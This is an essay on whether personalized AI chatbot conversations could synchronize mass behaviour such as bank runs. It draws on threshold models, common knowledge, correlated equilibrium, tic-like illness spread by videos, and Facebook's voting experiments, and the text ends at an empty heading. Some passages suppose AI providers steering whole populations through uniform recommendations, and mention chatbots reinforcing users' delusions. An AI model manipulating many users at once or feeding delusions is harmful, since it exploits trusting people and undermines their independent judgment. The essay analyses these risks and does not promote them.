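# Could Personalized AI Persuasion Synchronize the Behaviour of a Population?

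## What synchronized behaviour is and how it can arise

Synchronized behaviour is many people taking the same kind of action within a short time, in numbers that independent decisions would not produce. Examples include bank runs, riots and panic buying. The people involved can usually see one another or have all heard the same news. By contrast, millions of people now consult a handful of AI models in private, and each gets answers tailored to them. Could these conversations lead many people to take the same real-world action at about the same time, whether by design or by accident?

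Suppose a million customers of one bank use the same chatbot, and one morning each asks it whether to withdraw their savings that day. None of them sees the others' conversations. On an ordinary day, perhaps 1% of them would move their money for their own reasons, such as buying a house or getting a better interest rate elsewhere. If 15% move it before lunch, a common influence has linked their decisions.

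### Opinion, rate and timing

Discussions of AI persuasion often conflate three outcomes that would affect the bank very differently. The customers' average opinion may change, so that they trust the bank a little less but leave their money where it is. The average rate of action may change, so that 2% withdraw each day instead of 1%. Deposits then fall twice as fast, but no single day looks unusual. Or there may be a burst, in which many withdrawals happen on the same day.

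A burst can happen without anyone changing their opinion. People who already distrusted the bank can all act on the same morning because something prompted them to. This is mobilization (getting people to act on views they already hold) rather than persuasion. Persuasion can also change opinions without causing a burst. Experiments on persuasion mostly report a treatment effect, the average difference in outcome between people randomly assigned to a conversation and people who go without it. The average effect on withdrawals could be the same whether people withdraw their money gradually or all at once.

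### Three routes to a burst

The simplest way for behaviour to synchronize is through a common driver, a single cause that reaches many people separately. A news report can be a common driver, and so can a change to an AI model that they all use. If a company changed its chatbot overnight so that its answers about bank safety became more pessimistic, the change could influence a million people in the same way on the same morning, without those people influencing one another.

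Contagion occurs when one person's behaviour makes another person more likely to do the same. For example, a man withdraws his savings and tells his sister, who then withdraws hers. A chatbot might prompt the first few withdrawals and play no part in the rest. Contagion is hard to establish from the outside because similar people tend to be connected already (sociologists call this homophily). Two colleagues who empty their accounts on the same day may have done so because they share an employer and similar worries, not because one influenced the other.

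The remaining route is coordination, where each person acts only if enough others will. A protester may want to march only in a crowd large enough to make arrest unlikely. A depositor may be happy to keep their money in a bank unless others are about to withdraw theirs. Because people act on what they expect of each other, they can all act at once without anyone going first.

Real episodes mix these mechanisms. A rumour reaches some people directly, they alarm their friends, and eventually even people who don't believe the rumour have reason to act because others believe it.

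All three routes also need something that sets the date. Corals release their eggs and sperm together by using the full moon as a cue. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) uses this example to show that a shared signal can synchronize creatures that do not reason about each other. A sudden common driver sets the date itself, while a slow one, such as advice that grows gloomier over a year, raises the rate of an action without producing a burst. Contagion bunches actions together only if each link takes hours rather than months. Coordination probably depends on a date most of all, since people who want to act together but cannot settle on a day will keep waiting. Users talk to a chatbot whenever they happen to open it, so its influence tends to spread out over time unless its answers name a day or respond to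 an event.

### How little correlation a burst needs

Some arithmetic helps here. Let N be the number of people, p the probability that any one of them acts on a given day, and ρ the pairwise correlation, meaning how far one person's acting predicts another's, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The number who act on a given day then has a mean of Np and a variance of

**N p(1−p) [1 + (N−1)ρ]**

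The term p(1−p) is the variance of a single yes-or-no decision. If N people decide independently, the variance of their total is the sum of N of these terms. Correlation adds another term for every ordered pair of people. A million people form almost a trillion ordered pairs, so the sum of these extra terms can be large even if each one is tiny. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and it is roughly the typical distance between one day's total and the mean.

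With N = 1,000,000 and p = 1%, the mean is 10,000 a day whatever the value of ρ. The spread around it changes enormously:

| Pairwise correlation ρ | One person's chance of acting, given that a particular other person acts | Standard deviation of the daily total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | about 100 |
| 0.001 | 1.1% | about 3,150 |
| 0.01 | 2% | about 9,950 |

When ρ is zero, there are between 9,800 and 10,200 withdrawals on nearly every day. Raising ρ to 0.01 makes the standard deviation almost as large as the mean. Yet nobody would notice this correlation by comparing two customers, and it would be hard to detect even in a small study. In a group of 100 people, it raises the standard deviation only from about 1.0 to 1.4.

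The standard deviation doesn't show how the variation is spread across days. A ρ of 0.01 fits a population whose daily total fluctuates from day to day, but it also fits one in which about 9,000 people act on each of 99 days out of 100 and 109,000 act on the remaining day. A bank would fear the second pattern. ρ also doesn't identify a cause, since a news story, a model update and a chain of worried phone calls can all produce the same value.

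Very successful persuasion might instead double p to 2% while leaving people independent. An average of 20,000 people would then act each day, with a standard deviation of about 140, so there would be no burst. Over a few months the bank would lose far more deposits than in the correlated case, and any experiment would record a huge effect. In the correlated case the average rate does not change, so a study that measured only averages would find no effect.

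### Thresholds

The formula takes the correlation as given, but it can arise because people's actions depend on what others do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), the classic starting point, defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. This is the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs. In a riot, the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, so cautious people have high thresholds, while an instigator has a threshold of zero.

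In Granovetter's example, 100 people are milling around in a square. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 starts the riot by breaking a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot ends with one rioter because nobody joins the instigator.

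If r(t) is the proportion of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the proportion whose thresholds are x or lower, then r(t+1) = F[r(t)]. For example, if 60% have joined so far, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will have joined by the next period. The process stops when F(r) = r.

Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting that radicals had rioted in the first crowd, and that a lone troublemaker had broken a window in front of solid citizens in the second. Yet the two crowds differ only by one step in one person's threshold. He therefore warned against inferring people's dispositions from what a crowd ends up doing.

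The size of a persuasive effect therefore need not predict the size of its result. In the second crowd, a chatbot that lowered one person's threshold from 2 to 1 would cause a riot of 100 people. A chatbot that lowered the threshold of everyone in the more cautious half by ten would not change the riot's size, because there would still be no one with a threshold of 1.

Real crowds are probably less sensitive to their exact make-up than this model implies. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that adding a small amount of randomness to individual behaviour in the model reduces this sensitivity and so makes the outcome more predictable. Someone with a threshold of 2 will occasionally act after seeing only one other person act, which allows the cascade to continue even if nobody has a threshold of 1. A planner could then not rely on one well-chosen nudge to decide the outcome, though the absence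 of one person would not reliably prevent a cascade either.

The people in Granovetter's square can also see who has joined. Chatbot users, alone with their screens, cannot.

### Why a private message may not be enough

In *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (2001) based a theory of public ceremonies on the idea that, in a coordination problem, receiving a message is not enough to make a person act. I will act only if you do, so I need to know that you got the message too. You are in the same position, so I also need to know that you know I got it, and so on without end. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

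Chwe gives the example of two co-workers separated on a packed bus. An acquaintance on the pavement calls out to invite them both for a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does. If both hear the call but neither can tell whether the other heard, they stay on the bus. But if they catch each other's eye as the acquaintance calls, they both get off.

A closer parallel to chatbots comes from the 1996 Republican primary. A firm working for Bob Dole's campaign made more than ten thousand phone calls to Iowa voters, attacking the tax plan of his opponent Steve Forbes. A campaign spokesperson defended the calls by saying that they matched the campaign's television commercials. Chwe considers the wording irrelevant, because someone who watches a commercial knows that others are watching it, while someone who answers the phone has little idea whether anyone else got the same call. Governments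 can exploit this uncertainty. After an attempt to raise the price of bread set off riots in Egypt in 1977, the authorities began shrinking the loaves gradually. A customer who noticed a smaller loaf might not know how many others had noticed.

A conversation with a chatbot resembles the phone call, and personalization (fitting a message to what is known about one person) makes it even less like the commercial, since two users who compare their conversations may find that they received quite different arguments. This is a serious problem for the idea that private AI conversations could produce coordinated action, because they can change one person's willingness to act without showing that others are willing. In Granovetter's terms, a conversation may lower my threshold from 1,000 people to 500, but I still won't act if I see nobody else acting.

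Experiments support Chwe fairly well. *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one in which participants played a baker deciding whether to make hot dog buns, a good choice only if the butcher was making hot dogs. When participants learned the day's price privately, about 10% chose to make buns. When a messenger told them that the butcher knew the price too, just under half did. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014) reports that more participants made buns when a loudspeaker announced the price to both baker and butcher than in either of those conditions.

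There is also evidence from outside the laboratory, though it concerns attitudes rather than action on a particular day. In Mexico, the political scientist Eric Arias studied an audio soap opera that challenged violence against women. EGAP's *How Media Influence Social Norms* explains that some villagers could hear it over a public loudspeaker, while others, out of range, were invited to listen privately on an audio CD. Arias found no evidence that private listening changed anything. Public transmission, which let listeners know that their neighbours were hearing the programme too, increased rejection of the violence and support for gender equality. This doesn't mean that private messages never persuade, since AI conversations do shift opinions in experiments.

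People also make mistakes about what is public, which weakens the objection somewhat. De Freitas and his co-authors asked participants to read short stories and judge what the characters could justifiably believe about each other's knowledge. When two characters had witnessed an event together, participants endorsed beliefs nested to any depth 63.3% of the time, as common knowledge would warrant. They also did so 23.3% of the time when only one character had witnessed the event and the other had learned of it without the first one knowing. The participants were judging fictional people and had nothing at stake, but some users might still come away from a private conversation with an unfounded sense that everybody now knows what they were told.

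### One adviser who talks to everyone

A million people can coordinate their behaviour without seeing each other if they all consult the same trusted adviser and it can tell each of them what to expect of the others. The game theorist Robert Aumann worked out the underlying idea, called correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A correlated equilibrium is a rule for giving out recommendations such that each person does best to follow their own, provided that everyone else follows theirs.

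The standard example is a traffic light. *NETS 412* (Roth, 2017), a set of lecture notes, models two drivers meeting at a crossing. A driver who goes while the other stops gains 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and if both go, each loses 100. Without a light, the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy has each driver going with probability 1/101. Both then stop 98% of the time, they crash about once in ten thousand meetings, and neither gains anything on average. With a light, exactly one driver goes each time, so they never crash, and each gets the green half the time. Each driver sees only their own signal, but a driver who sees red knows that the other has green, so it makes sense to stop.

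A traffic light coordinates two drivers by stopping one while the other goes. An adviser could also coordinate people by recommending the same action to everyone. For example, if depositors believed that their chatbot was recommending withdrawal to all of its users today, each would have evidence of what the others were about to do and when, even if the conversations were private and the wording was personalized.

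Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested how readily people obey such an adviser. Subjects played a game much like the one at the crossing and received private recommendations. They typically followed these only when obeying was each player's best choice if the other obeyed, and when the scheme paid better than the equilibria the players could reach without it. One set of recommendations met the first condition but would have paid 4.8 each, against 5.4 in the symmetric equilibrium without advice, and subjects followed it less often. They also followed another set less often, which promised 6.8 each but gave players a reason to disobey. Subjects sometimes disobeyed under every scheme.

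That experiment has limited implications for chatbots. The recommendations were private, but the experimenters publicly announced the probabilities from which they drew them. Similarly, drivers have all learned the same traffic code and know that other drivers have too. Coordination therefore still needs common knowledge, but of the rule that generates the messages rather than of the messages themselves, and chatbot users have no announced rule of this kind. Also, it is always an equilibrium for everyone to ignore the adviser. If I expect everyone else to disregard their advice, I have no reason to use mine to predict what they will do.

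Theorists have asked whether a clever enough adviser could remove this second problem. *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2024) studies an adviser who wants people to act but fears that they will settle on the equilibrium with the least action. Its leading example has two investors. Investing costs one of them 7 and the other 8. Each gains 3 if the other also invests, and a further 9 if conditions are good, which happens half the time. With plain recommendations, the adviser can get an average of 1.9 of them to invest, but in another equilibrium neither ever does.

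A more elaborate scheme rules out that outcome. Each investor privately receives a number. An investor who gets a 1 is almost certain that conditions are good, and invests regardless of what the other does. An investor who gets a 2 knows that the other has either a 1 or a 3, and the adviser has set the odds so that the chance of a 1 is enough to make investing worthwhile. The same reasoning then applies to an investor who gets a 3, and to each higher number in turn. The average number who invest falls to just under 1.5, but investing is now the only rational response to any number in this sequence.

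The scheme depends on privacy, which is an obstacle in Chwe's account. Morris and his co-authors show that public signals could not come close to the same result. They also find that, under fairly general conditions, the adviser does best when either everyone acts or no one does. In the example, the best plan produces this all-or-nothing behaviour even though the adviser cares only about the average number of investors. But the theory assumes that investors understand the adviser's whole scheme, trust the adviser to stick to it, and reason through a long chain of inferences. Few people deciding what to do with their savings would come close to meeting these assumptions.

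*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) drops most of these demands by assuming that people do what their AI model recommends. The strategic players are the AI providers, each of which chooses instructions for all its clients. In one example, people meet in groups of three, and those who choose the majority option share a prize. One provider advises 90% of the population and another advises the other 10%. Each provider in effect tosses a coin and recommends the same option to all its clients, so at least 90% of the population makes the same choice. The clients never communicate and don't need to reason about what the others will do.

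As evidence that people might be that obedient, Shaki and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants agreed with an incorrect answer from ChatGPT in 9 of 13 cases, but they present their work as a possible trajectory, not a description of current systems. They also note that developers today typically optimize models to give each user a useful answer, not to steer a population. But an accidental burst would not require steering. If enough people take the same advice on the same day, the model acts as a common driver, whether or not any of them thought about the others.

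## Tic-like attacks among teenagers, 2019 to 2023

From 2019, clinics in several countries saw a growing number of young people with sudden tic-like attacks. Many had watched online videos of people with tics, and some shouted the same odd phrases as a man in the videos, which suggests a shared cause. The patients are not pretending. Some doctors consider the outbreak a new form of mass psychogenic illness, in which symptoms spread through a group without a physical cause such as a toxin or an infection.

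### Earlier outbreaks

Before these attacks, mass psychogenic illness nearly always affected people who could see or talk to one another, most often in schools. *The Rise of Functional Tic-Like Behaviors* (Martindale and Mink, 2022) describes two kinds. In the anxiety kind, people in a close group develop headaches, dizziness or rapid breathing after a sudden fright, and the symptoms typically pass within a day. In the motor kind, twitching or trouble walking develops gradually and takes weeks or months to subside.

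*Outbreak of Mass Sociogenic Illness in a School Feeding Program* (Haque, Kundu and colleagues, 2013) reconstructs an outbreak of the first kind almost minute by minute. On 27 October 2010, teachers at a primary school in north-west Bangladesh handed out the fortified biscuits that the World Food Programme supplied every day. One girl noticed that the label on her packet was black instead of blue. She told two classmates that the biscuits were poisonous and asked for a different packet, but her teacher insisted that she eat them. Within half an hour she had stomach pain and blurred vision, then fainted. Eighteen classmates fell ill within minutes, and 20 children from two other classes soon followed.

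The next day, 33 children at a second school developed similar symptoms, although they had received no biscuits that day. On 30 October, a girl at a third school told her classmates that children had died of biscuit poisoning, which she had heard from her aunt by phone the night before. Pupils there began to fall ill within half an hour of receiving their biscuits. The deaths were only a rumour. The investigators found no spoiled biscuits, and the factory had run out of blue ink. In all, 142 children from five schools went to hospital, and almost all went home within hours.

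Only 44 of the 142 met the investigators' definition of a case. The 33 at the second school did not count because they had eaten no biscuits, and most of the others reported little or nothing wrong. Many parents had rushed healthy children to hospital in case they fell ill too. This rush was also synchronized behaviour, but unlike the symptoms it was voluntary, and it may have been partly provoked on purpose. Members of one school's management committee told the investigators that local leaders had been spreading the rumours of deaths, and they suspected these leaders of taking money from rival biscuit factories. The investigators did not establish whether this was true.

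In March 2019, girls at a secondary school in Botswana developed abnormal leg movements and difficulty walking. *Predictors of mass psychogenic illness in a junior secondary school* (Siamisang, Phologolo and colleagues, 2022) is one of two studies that compared pupils who fell ill with schoolmates who did not. It drew on interviews with 142 affected girls and 202 unaffected ones. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of illness were about 13 times higher for boarders than for day pupils, though with a wide margin of error (4.7 to 37). Girls who had contact with sick classmates had roughly double the odds, and past traumatic events were linked to a somewhat smaller increase. Screening tests for anxiety and depression did not clearly separate the two groups. The number of cases rose sharply after officials decided to send affected girls to hospital, and the outbreak was still going on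 two months later.

Outbreaks of mass psychogenic illness have hit more than 130 schools in Nepal in a decade. Pupils typically fall to the ground shouting or crying, and people around them often blame spirits. Sapkota, Brunet and Kirmayer (2020), in *Characteristics of Adolescents Affected by Mass Psychogenic Illness Outbreaks in Schools*, compared 194 affected pupils at 12 schools with 190 others, mostly their close friends. Childhood neglect and abuse were more common among those affected. Of the cognitive and personality traits, hypnotizability had the strongest link with illness. But the factors did not predict who had fallen ill when the researchers combined them in a single model. Someone trying to start such an outbreak would probably have trouble identifying susceptible people in advance.

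The outbreak that most resembles the later one was in Le Roy, New York. Between August 2011 and January 2012, 19 people connected with the high school, all but one of them female, suddenly developed tic-like symptoms. Martindale and Mink note that they became a single group of friends only because of their illness, and that some posted videos of their symptoms on YouTube and Facebook. The state health department concluded that it was mass psychogenic illness. Intense press interest seems to have worsened the outbreak, which faded quickly once the diagnosis was settled. In 2012, Bartholomew and two co-authors wrote that it was unclear whether such an illness could spread among people connected only through social media.

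### From one YouTube channel to eight clinics

In February 2019, a 22-year-old German launched a YouTube channel called *Gewitter im Kopf* ("thunderstorm in the brain") about living with Tourette syndrome. It gained a million subscribers in less than three months. In May, a Tourette clinic at Hannover Medical School saw its first patient whose symptoms closely resembled his.

Tourette syndrome usually begins between the ages of four and seven, affects boys more than three times as often as girls, and starts gradually with small tics such as blinking or throat-clearing. The new patients were mostly teenagers or young adults, and their symptoms tended to appear abruptly and involved large arm movements, swearing or whole sentences. Doctors call these functional tic-like behaviours, meaning that they come from how the brain is working and not from damage to it.

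In August 2021, Müller-Vahl, Pisarenko and colleagues described the Hannover patients in *Stop that! It's not Tourette's*. The patients had no personal contact with the YouTuber or with one another, yet they shouted some of the same German words, including "Pommes" (chips) and "Fliegende Haie" (flying sharks). They also threw pens at school and crushed eggs in the kitchen. The researchers proposed the term "mass social media-induced illness" for an outbreak that spreads only through social media.

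Fremer, Szejko and colleagues (2022) gave a fuller account in *Mass social media-induced illness presenting with Tourette-like behavior*. Between May 2019 and September 2021, the clinic diagnosed 44 people with functional symptoms after exposure to the channel, and 32 took part in the study. The participants were 11 to 53 years old, with a median age of 18, and half were male. Symptoms had started abruptly in 27 of them.

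The YouTuber calls his condition "Gisela", and 17 of the 32 patients had also given theirs an old-fashioned German first name, such as Günter or Helga. This was the most telling similarity to the videos. Swearing is weaker evidence of copying, because most people already associate it with Tourette syndrome. But the patients also differed from each other, with 471 different vocal symptoms among them. The most common, a swear word, occurred in only 13 patients.

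All but two of the patients had other psychiatric symptoms. Nearly half had experienced bullying, and 15 also had Tourette syndrome. The interviewers found something that might be keeping the symptoms going in all but one patient. Nineteen had gained privileges, such as permission to leave the classroom whenever they wanted, and 18 received more affection or attention. Eleven had presented their own symptoms on social media as tics. Müller-Vahl and her co-authors suspect that such posts give others new models to imitate. If so, contagion added to the effect of the original channel.

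Doctors elsewhere saw similar cases. *Rapid Onset Functional Tic-Like Behaviors in Young Females During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Pringsheim, Ganos and colleagues, 2021) pooled observations from eight clinics in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The patients were almost all girls and young women aged 12 to 25, and their symptoms were strikingly alike across the clinics. In Calgary, 18 of 20 patients repeated random words or phrases, such as "knock knock", "woo hoo" and "beans". Five of the clinics compared their referrals before the pandemic with those in the first half of 2021. The share of cases in which functional tics were the main problem rose from 1–2% to as many as 35%, according to *'Outbreak' of Sudden Tics Among Teen Girls Has Surprising Global Similarity* (Psychiatric News, 2022).

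### Did the videos cause it?

The timing of the German outbreak makes it hard to dismiss the videos as a cause. Of the 32 Hannover patients, 19 developed symptoms before COVID-19 reached Germany, so lockdowns cannot have started the outbreak. Fremer and her co-authors accept that the pandemic may have contributed to it later by increasing stress and time online.

The sex of the patients also fits the idea that people imitate someone they identify with. Half of the patients in Hannover were male, while about nine in ten were female in Canada, where Müller-Vahl and colleagues think the main model was a young woman on TikTok. But the researchers offered this explanation after seeing the numbers, and two countries provide only a weak test of it.

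Outside Germany, the videos are difficult to separate from the pandemic. All 20 Calgary patients fell ill after 1 March 2020, when teenagers were both more isolated and more often online. The evidence on exposure is also uneven. Gary, Shaw and McGuire (2026), in *A systematic review to characterize functional tic-like behaviors*, brought together 39 studies, some with overlapping patients. The share of patients who had seen tics online varied enormously:

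| Patients | Number | Share exposed to tic content online |
|---|---|---|
| Hannover | 32 | 100% (a condition of inclusion) |
| Calgary | 20 | 100% |
| Denmark, first series | 28 | 96% |
| Denmark, larger series | 53 | 57% |
| International registry | 294 | 57% |
| Birmingham, UK | 105 | 50% |
| Sydney | 22 | 18% |

The Hannover study included only people who had watched the channel, so its figure is not evidence that the channel caused the attacks. In the eight-clinic study, Pringsheim and her co-authors reported that all the Calgary patients had fallen ill after watching influencers, and they concluded that the videos could not be a necessary cause. Psychiatric News wrongly wrote that the patients at all eight clinics had fallen ill after watching influencers. Some of the low figures may be too low, because younger children in particular tended to disclose what they had watched only after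 careful questioning.

Even if 100% of patients had seen the videos, that would mean little without knowing how many healthy teenagers had seen them too. One Canadian study in the review found no significant difference in exposure to tic content between 35 patients, people with Tourette syndrome and people with neither condition. That counts against a simple account in which watching more makes a person ill, but the videos could still contribute. If almost every teenager has seen them, exposure cannot explain who falls ill, just as exposure to a common cold virus does not explain who catches a cold in a crowded office.

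Some clusters probably spread in person, as earlier outbreaks had. *Rapid onset of functional tic-like behaviors among adolescent girls* (Firestone, Holzbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes an investigation of eight girls at one Minnesota high school who fell ill in autumn 2021. *Functional Tic-like Behaviors* (Cavanna, Spini and colleagues, 2024) reports that all eight had seen tics in person, but only three had seen them on social media. The investigators thought direct contact between the girls was the likely driver, as in Le Roy.

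The apparent rise could have come from changes in who went to a clinic and how doctors labelled their symptoms. In *A Call for Caution*, a reply by researchers, clinicians and people with tics, Conelea, Bervoets and colleagues (2022) objected that the Hannover team had published no rates from before and during the pandemic. They also warned that doctors might be mislabelling girls who had Tourette syndrome, since girls' tics tend to start later and be more complex than boys'. These concerns have some merit. Calgary's registry, for example, only added functional tic-like behaviours as a diagnosis in 2020.

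But relabelling is unlikely to explain most of the increase. At one Boston hospital, new cases of functional tics rose from 2 before the pandemic to 17 after it began, while ordinary tic disorders barely changed, from 114 to 112. If more people had simply sought help, both numbers would have risen, and if doctors had relabelled ordinary tics as functional, the second would have fallen. Cavanna and colleagues also cite a population-based study in England, which found a more than fourfold increase in teenage girls developing tic-like behaviours. The clinics had already seen the rise by the first half of 2021, so coverage of their own papers came too late to explain it, though that coverage may have changed how doctors labelled later patients.

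Prior anxiety better explains who fell ill than what their symptoms were. In the international registry, 66% of patients had an anxiety disorder and 80% had at least one other psychiatric condition. But there were anxious teenagers long before 2019, and anxiety doesn't explain why a person would shout about flying sharks. Most plausibly, stress and existing vulnerability made some people susceptible, and their symptoms took their form from the videos. The evidence for this is strong in Germany and weaker elsewhere. Gary and colleagues found no study that had followed patients and a comparison group forward in time, which a firmer answer would need.

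The course of the illness suggests that the symptoms may start for one reason and persist for another. For *Long-Term Follow-Up of Patients with Mass Social Media-Induced Illness*, Hartung, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 of 53 Hannover patients an average of 26 months after their first assessment. Seven had recovered completely, 19 had improved, four were unchanged and none were worse. Patients who had cut their daily time on social media did not do significantly better than the rest, but the study measured total time, not time spent watching tics. Patients did better if they were younger, had received a diagnosis early, or had stopped gaining attention or privileges from their symptoms. Eleven said that simply knowing the correct diagnosis had helped.

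These results may slightly overstate the improvement, because 23 patients did not take part and the rest judged their own progress or relied on a parent's view. In a Calgary study of 83 patients, symptoms also improved on average over a year, but between 19% and 25% of patients got worse in each six-month period.

### How few viewers fell ill

By December 2021, *Gewitter im Kopf* had 2.2 million subscribers and about 316 million views. The Hannover clinic had diagnosed 44 people by September 2021, or about one for every 50,000 subscribers and seven million views. On TikTok, videos tagged #tourette had 4.9 billion views by the time of Martindale and Mink's review, while the largest international registry held 294 patients. Even if the clinics missed 99 of every 100 cases, the great majority of viewers must not have developed tics.

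Nobody can calculate an exact rate from these figures. View counts don't show how many people watched, because one fan may watch hundreds of videos, and a video with several hashtags may be counted under each. The number of cases is just as uncertain. Specialist clinics see only patients referred by other doctors, many patients were misdiagnosed at first, and some of those in the registry had not reported seeing any tic videos. Any rate would also have to be compared with the rate at which people would have developed similar symptoms anyway.

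A German household survey that tried to count cases outside clinics produced a very different estimate. Among 9,253 people, it identified between 16 and 33 with probable social media-induced symptoms, or roughly one in 580 to one in 280. At that rate, Germany would have well over 100,000 cases. But the survey relied on self-reports, and the reviewers who included it in the 2026 review rated its quality as low. The wider group of 33 had an average age of about 30 at onset and was three-quarters male, unlike the patients in most clinics, so the survey may have counted many people who did not have this illness.

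The cases were also spread out in time. The Hannover clinic diagnosed its 44 patients over more than two years. People watched the channel whenever they liked, and nothing in it set a date for symptoms to begin. In the first Bangladeshi school, by contrast, 39 children fell ill within about half an hour, because the biscuits had arrived at the same moment and the children could see one another collapse. The clinics saw a large rise in the rate of an illness, but the cases did not come all at once, as withdrawals do in a bank run.

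### From videos to chatbots

A common template can therefore produce very similar behaviour in people who never meet. In this outbreak it did so over months, in a small and often vulnerable minority who did not choose the behaviour. The lack of choice limits the comparison with a bank run or a protest. A patient who shouts a phrase from a video has not weighed up reasons for shouting it, whereas someone who moves their savings usually thinks they have a reason. So the spread of tics through videos is not evidence that a persuasive message can spread decisions.

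Private conversations with a chatbot do share some features with the videos, including repetition and attention. The YouTuber repeated his most popular symptoms many times, and people who use a chatbot every day can return to the same idea just as often. The Hannover patients received extra attention from family, friends and followers, but a chatbot can itself respond to every symptom a user describes, at any hour, so its effect might be stronger than a video's. Fascinated replies might help keep a symptom going, much as chatbots have reinforced some users' delusions, while a calm explanation of functional symptoms might help it stop.

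Identification may also carry over to chatbots. Hannover patients said they admired the YouTuber for being open about his condition and successful despite it. Some users become attached to a chatbot, but it has no illness for them to share, and it is less clear what imitating it would involve.

The main thing missing from a text conversation with an AI is someone whose movements users can see. Alexander Münchau, a German movement disorder specialist, told Psychiatric News that people can pick up movements from others automatically and without being aware of it. Personalization makes copying even less likely, because users do not all receive the same replies. They would have a common pattern to copy only if the AI kept returning to the same words or ideas.

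However, the anxiety kind of outbreak depends less on having something to watch. The girl at the third Bangladeshi school had heard about the biscuits only by phone, and her story frightened her classmates before anyone there fell ill. A chatbot that told many worried parents on the same morning that a school meal was unsafe could plausibly send some of them to hospital with healthy children. But the parents would all need to ask at about the same time, probably prompted by a rumour or a news story.

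## Facebook's voting message to 61 million users in 2010

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook randomly chose which users saw a message encouraging them to vote, and researchers later checked public records to see who had voted. Random assignment let them separate the message's effect from other influences on users. Doctors studying the tic-like attacks had struggled to do this for the videos because they could not choose who watched them. Few studies offer better evidence that one online message can lead many people to take the same real-world action on the same day.

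### Who saw what

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that included every US user aged 18 or over who opened Facebook on election day. About 60 million of them saw a "social message" at the top of their News Feed, the running list of friends' posts. It encouraged them to vote and included a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button, a counter of users who had reported voting, and the profile pictures of up to six friends who had clicked the button. Another 611,000 users saw an "informational message", which was the same but without the pictures. A control group of 613,000 saw no message.

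People may click "I Voted" to look good to their friends, so the researchers also matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw the social message than in the control group, or roughly one extra voter for every 250 people. The standard error was 0.17 points, so the effect is probably real, but its true size could be from about 0.06 to 0.72 points.

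People who saw the informational message voted at the same rate as the control group. Both messages had the counter, so learning that many strangers had voted apparently made little difference, while seeing that a few friends had voted did. But the estimate for the informational message is imprecise, and the data would also fit an effect of half a percentage point in either direction.

The faces raised the share of users who clicked "I Voted" by 2.08 points, from 17.96% to 20.04%, but raised the share who actually voted by only 0.39 points. A study that used clicks to measure voting would have overstated the effect about fivefold.

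### Votes gained through friends

The researchers again relied on random assignment to estimate how far the effect spread. They could compare users whose close friend was shown the social message with users whose close friend was not. Because chance decided which friends saw it, the two groups should be alike on average, however similar users are to their own friends. If the first group votes more often, the messages shown to their friends must be the reason.

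Ordinary statistical tests assume independent observations, but people in a network don't behave independently. So Bond and his colleagues kept the friendships and voting records fixed, shuffled which users counted as having seen the message, and recalculated the effect many times to find how large an effect could appear by chance.

The researchers ranked friendships by how often the two people interacted on Facebook. The average user had 149 friends, of whom about 10 (7%) counted as close. For each close friend who saw the social message, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. In 95% of the shuffles, the figure was between −0.181 and 0.174. Other friends had no detectable effect on whether the user voted, although they did affect clicking.

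Bond and colleagues estimated that the message gained about 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 through close friends. The direct figure is smaller than 0.39% of 60 million people, which is over 230,000, because the researchers counted only users whom they could match to a voting record, then scaled up to the whole country. They did not know whether the message worked equally well on users they could not match.

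The figure for friends is less certain because it comes from multiplying a small, uncertain effect by a large number of friendships, and the researchers acknowledge that their cut-off for a close friend was arbitrary. It also measures the effect of a friend seeing the message, which is slightly different from the effect of a friend voting, because someone who saw it might have reminded a housemate to vote without voting themselves. Facebook also passed on some of the influence itself, since each click could put a user's face in the messages their friends saw.

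### The 2012 repeat

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) reported a second experiment, run on the day of the 2012 presidential election, in *Social influence and political mobilization*. The 2010 experiment had combined a banner at the top of the page with News Feed stories about friends who had voted, and the 2012 experiment separated them. Facebook gave 96% of users both, 1% neither, and the rest only one.

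| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on turnout (percentage points) | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Effect of each close friend's message (percentage points) | 0.224 | 0.10 |
| Close friends per user | about 10 | about 5 |
| Extra votes gained directly | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Extra votes gained through friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |

The direct total rose because Facebook had more users. A smaller effect per person is expected in a presidential election, because campaigns have already contacted many of the people who might be persuaded to vote. It may also reflect a change in method. Facebook had sent some users in the banner group a phone notification, which drew in people who would not otherwise have visited the site. To keep the groups comparable, the researchers had to include matched users who never logged in. Adjusting for their inclusion raises the effect to about 0.35 points, close to the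 2010 result.

The repeat experiment supports the original fairly well, but it isn't decisive. The difference in turnout, 74.08% against 73.91%, could have been chance. It became statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010. They also used a stricter definition of a close friend, and three of them had worked on the first experiment.

Only the banner's effect spread to friends. The News Feed stories had almost no effect on recipients' close friends, perhaps because the stories competed with other posts and had no button or polling-place link.

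A more recent experiment, *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* (2026), put voting reminders into a simulated version of Facebook. Among 267 people who saw them, the number who had heard of a coming special election rose from 55 to 131, compared with a rise from 44 to 50 in a control group of the same size. The experiment measured awareness and stated intentions but not turnout, and the gap between clicks and votes in 2010 is a good reason not to infer turnout from either.

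### Emotional posts

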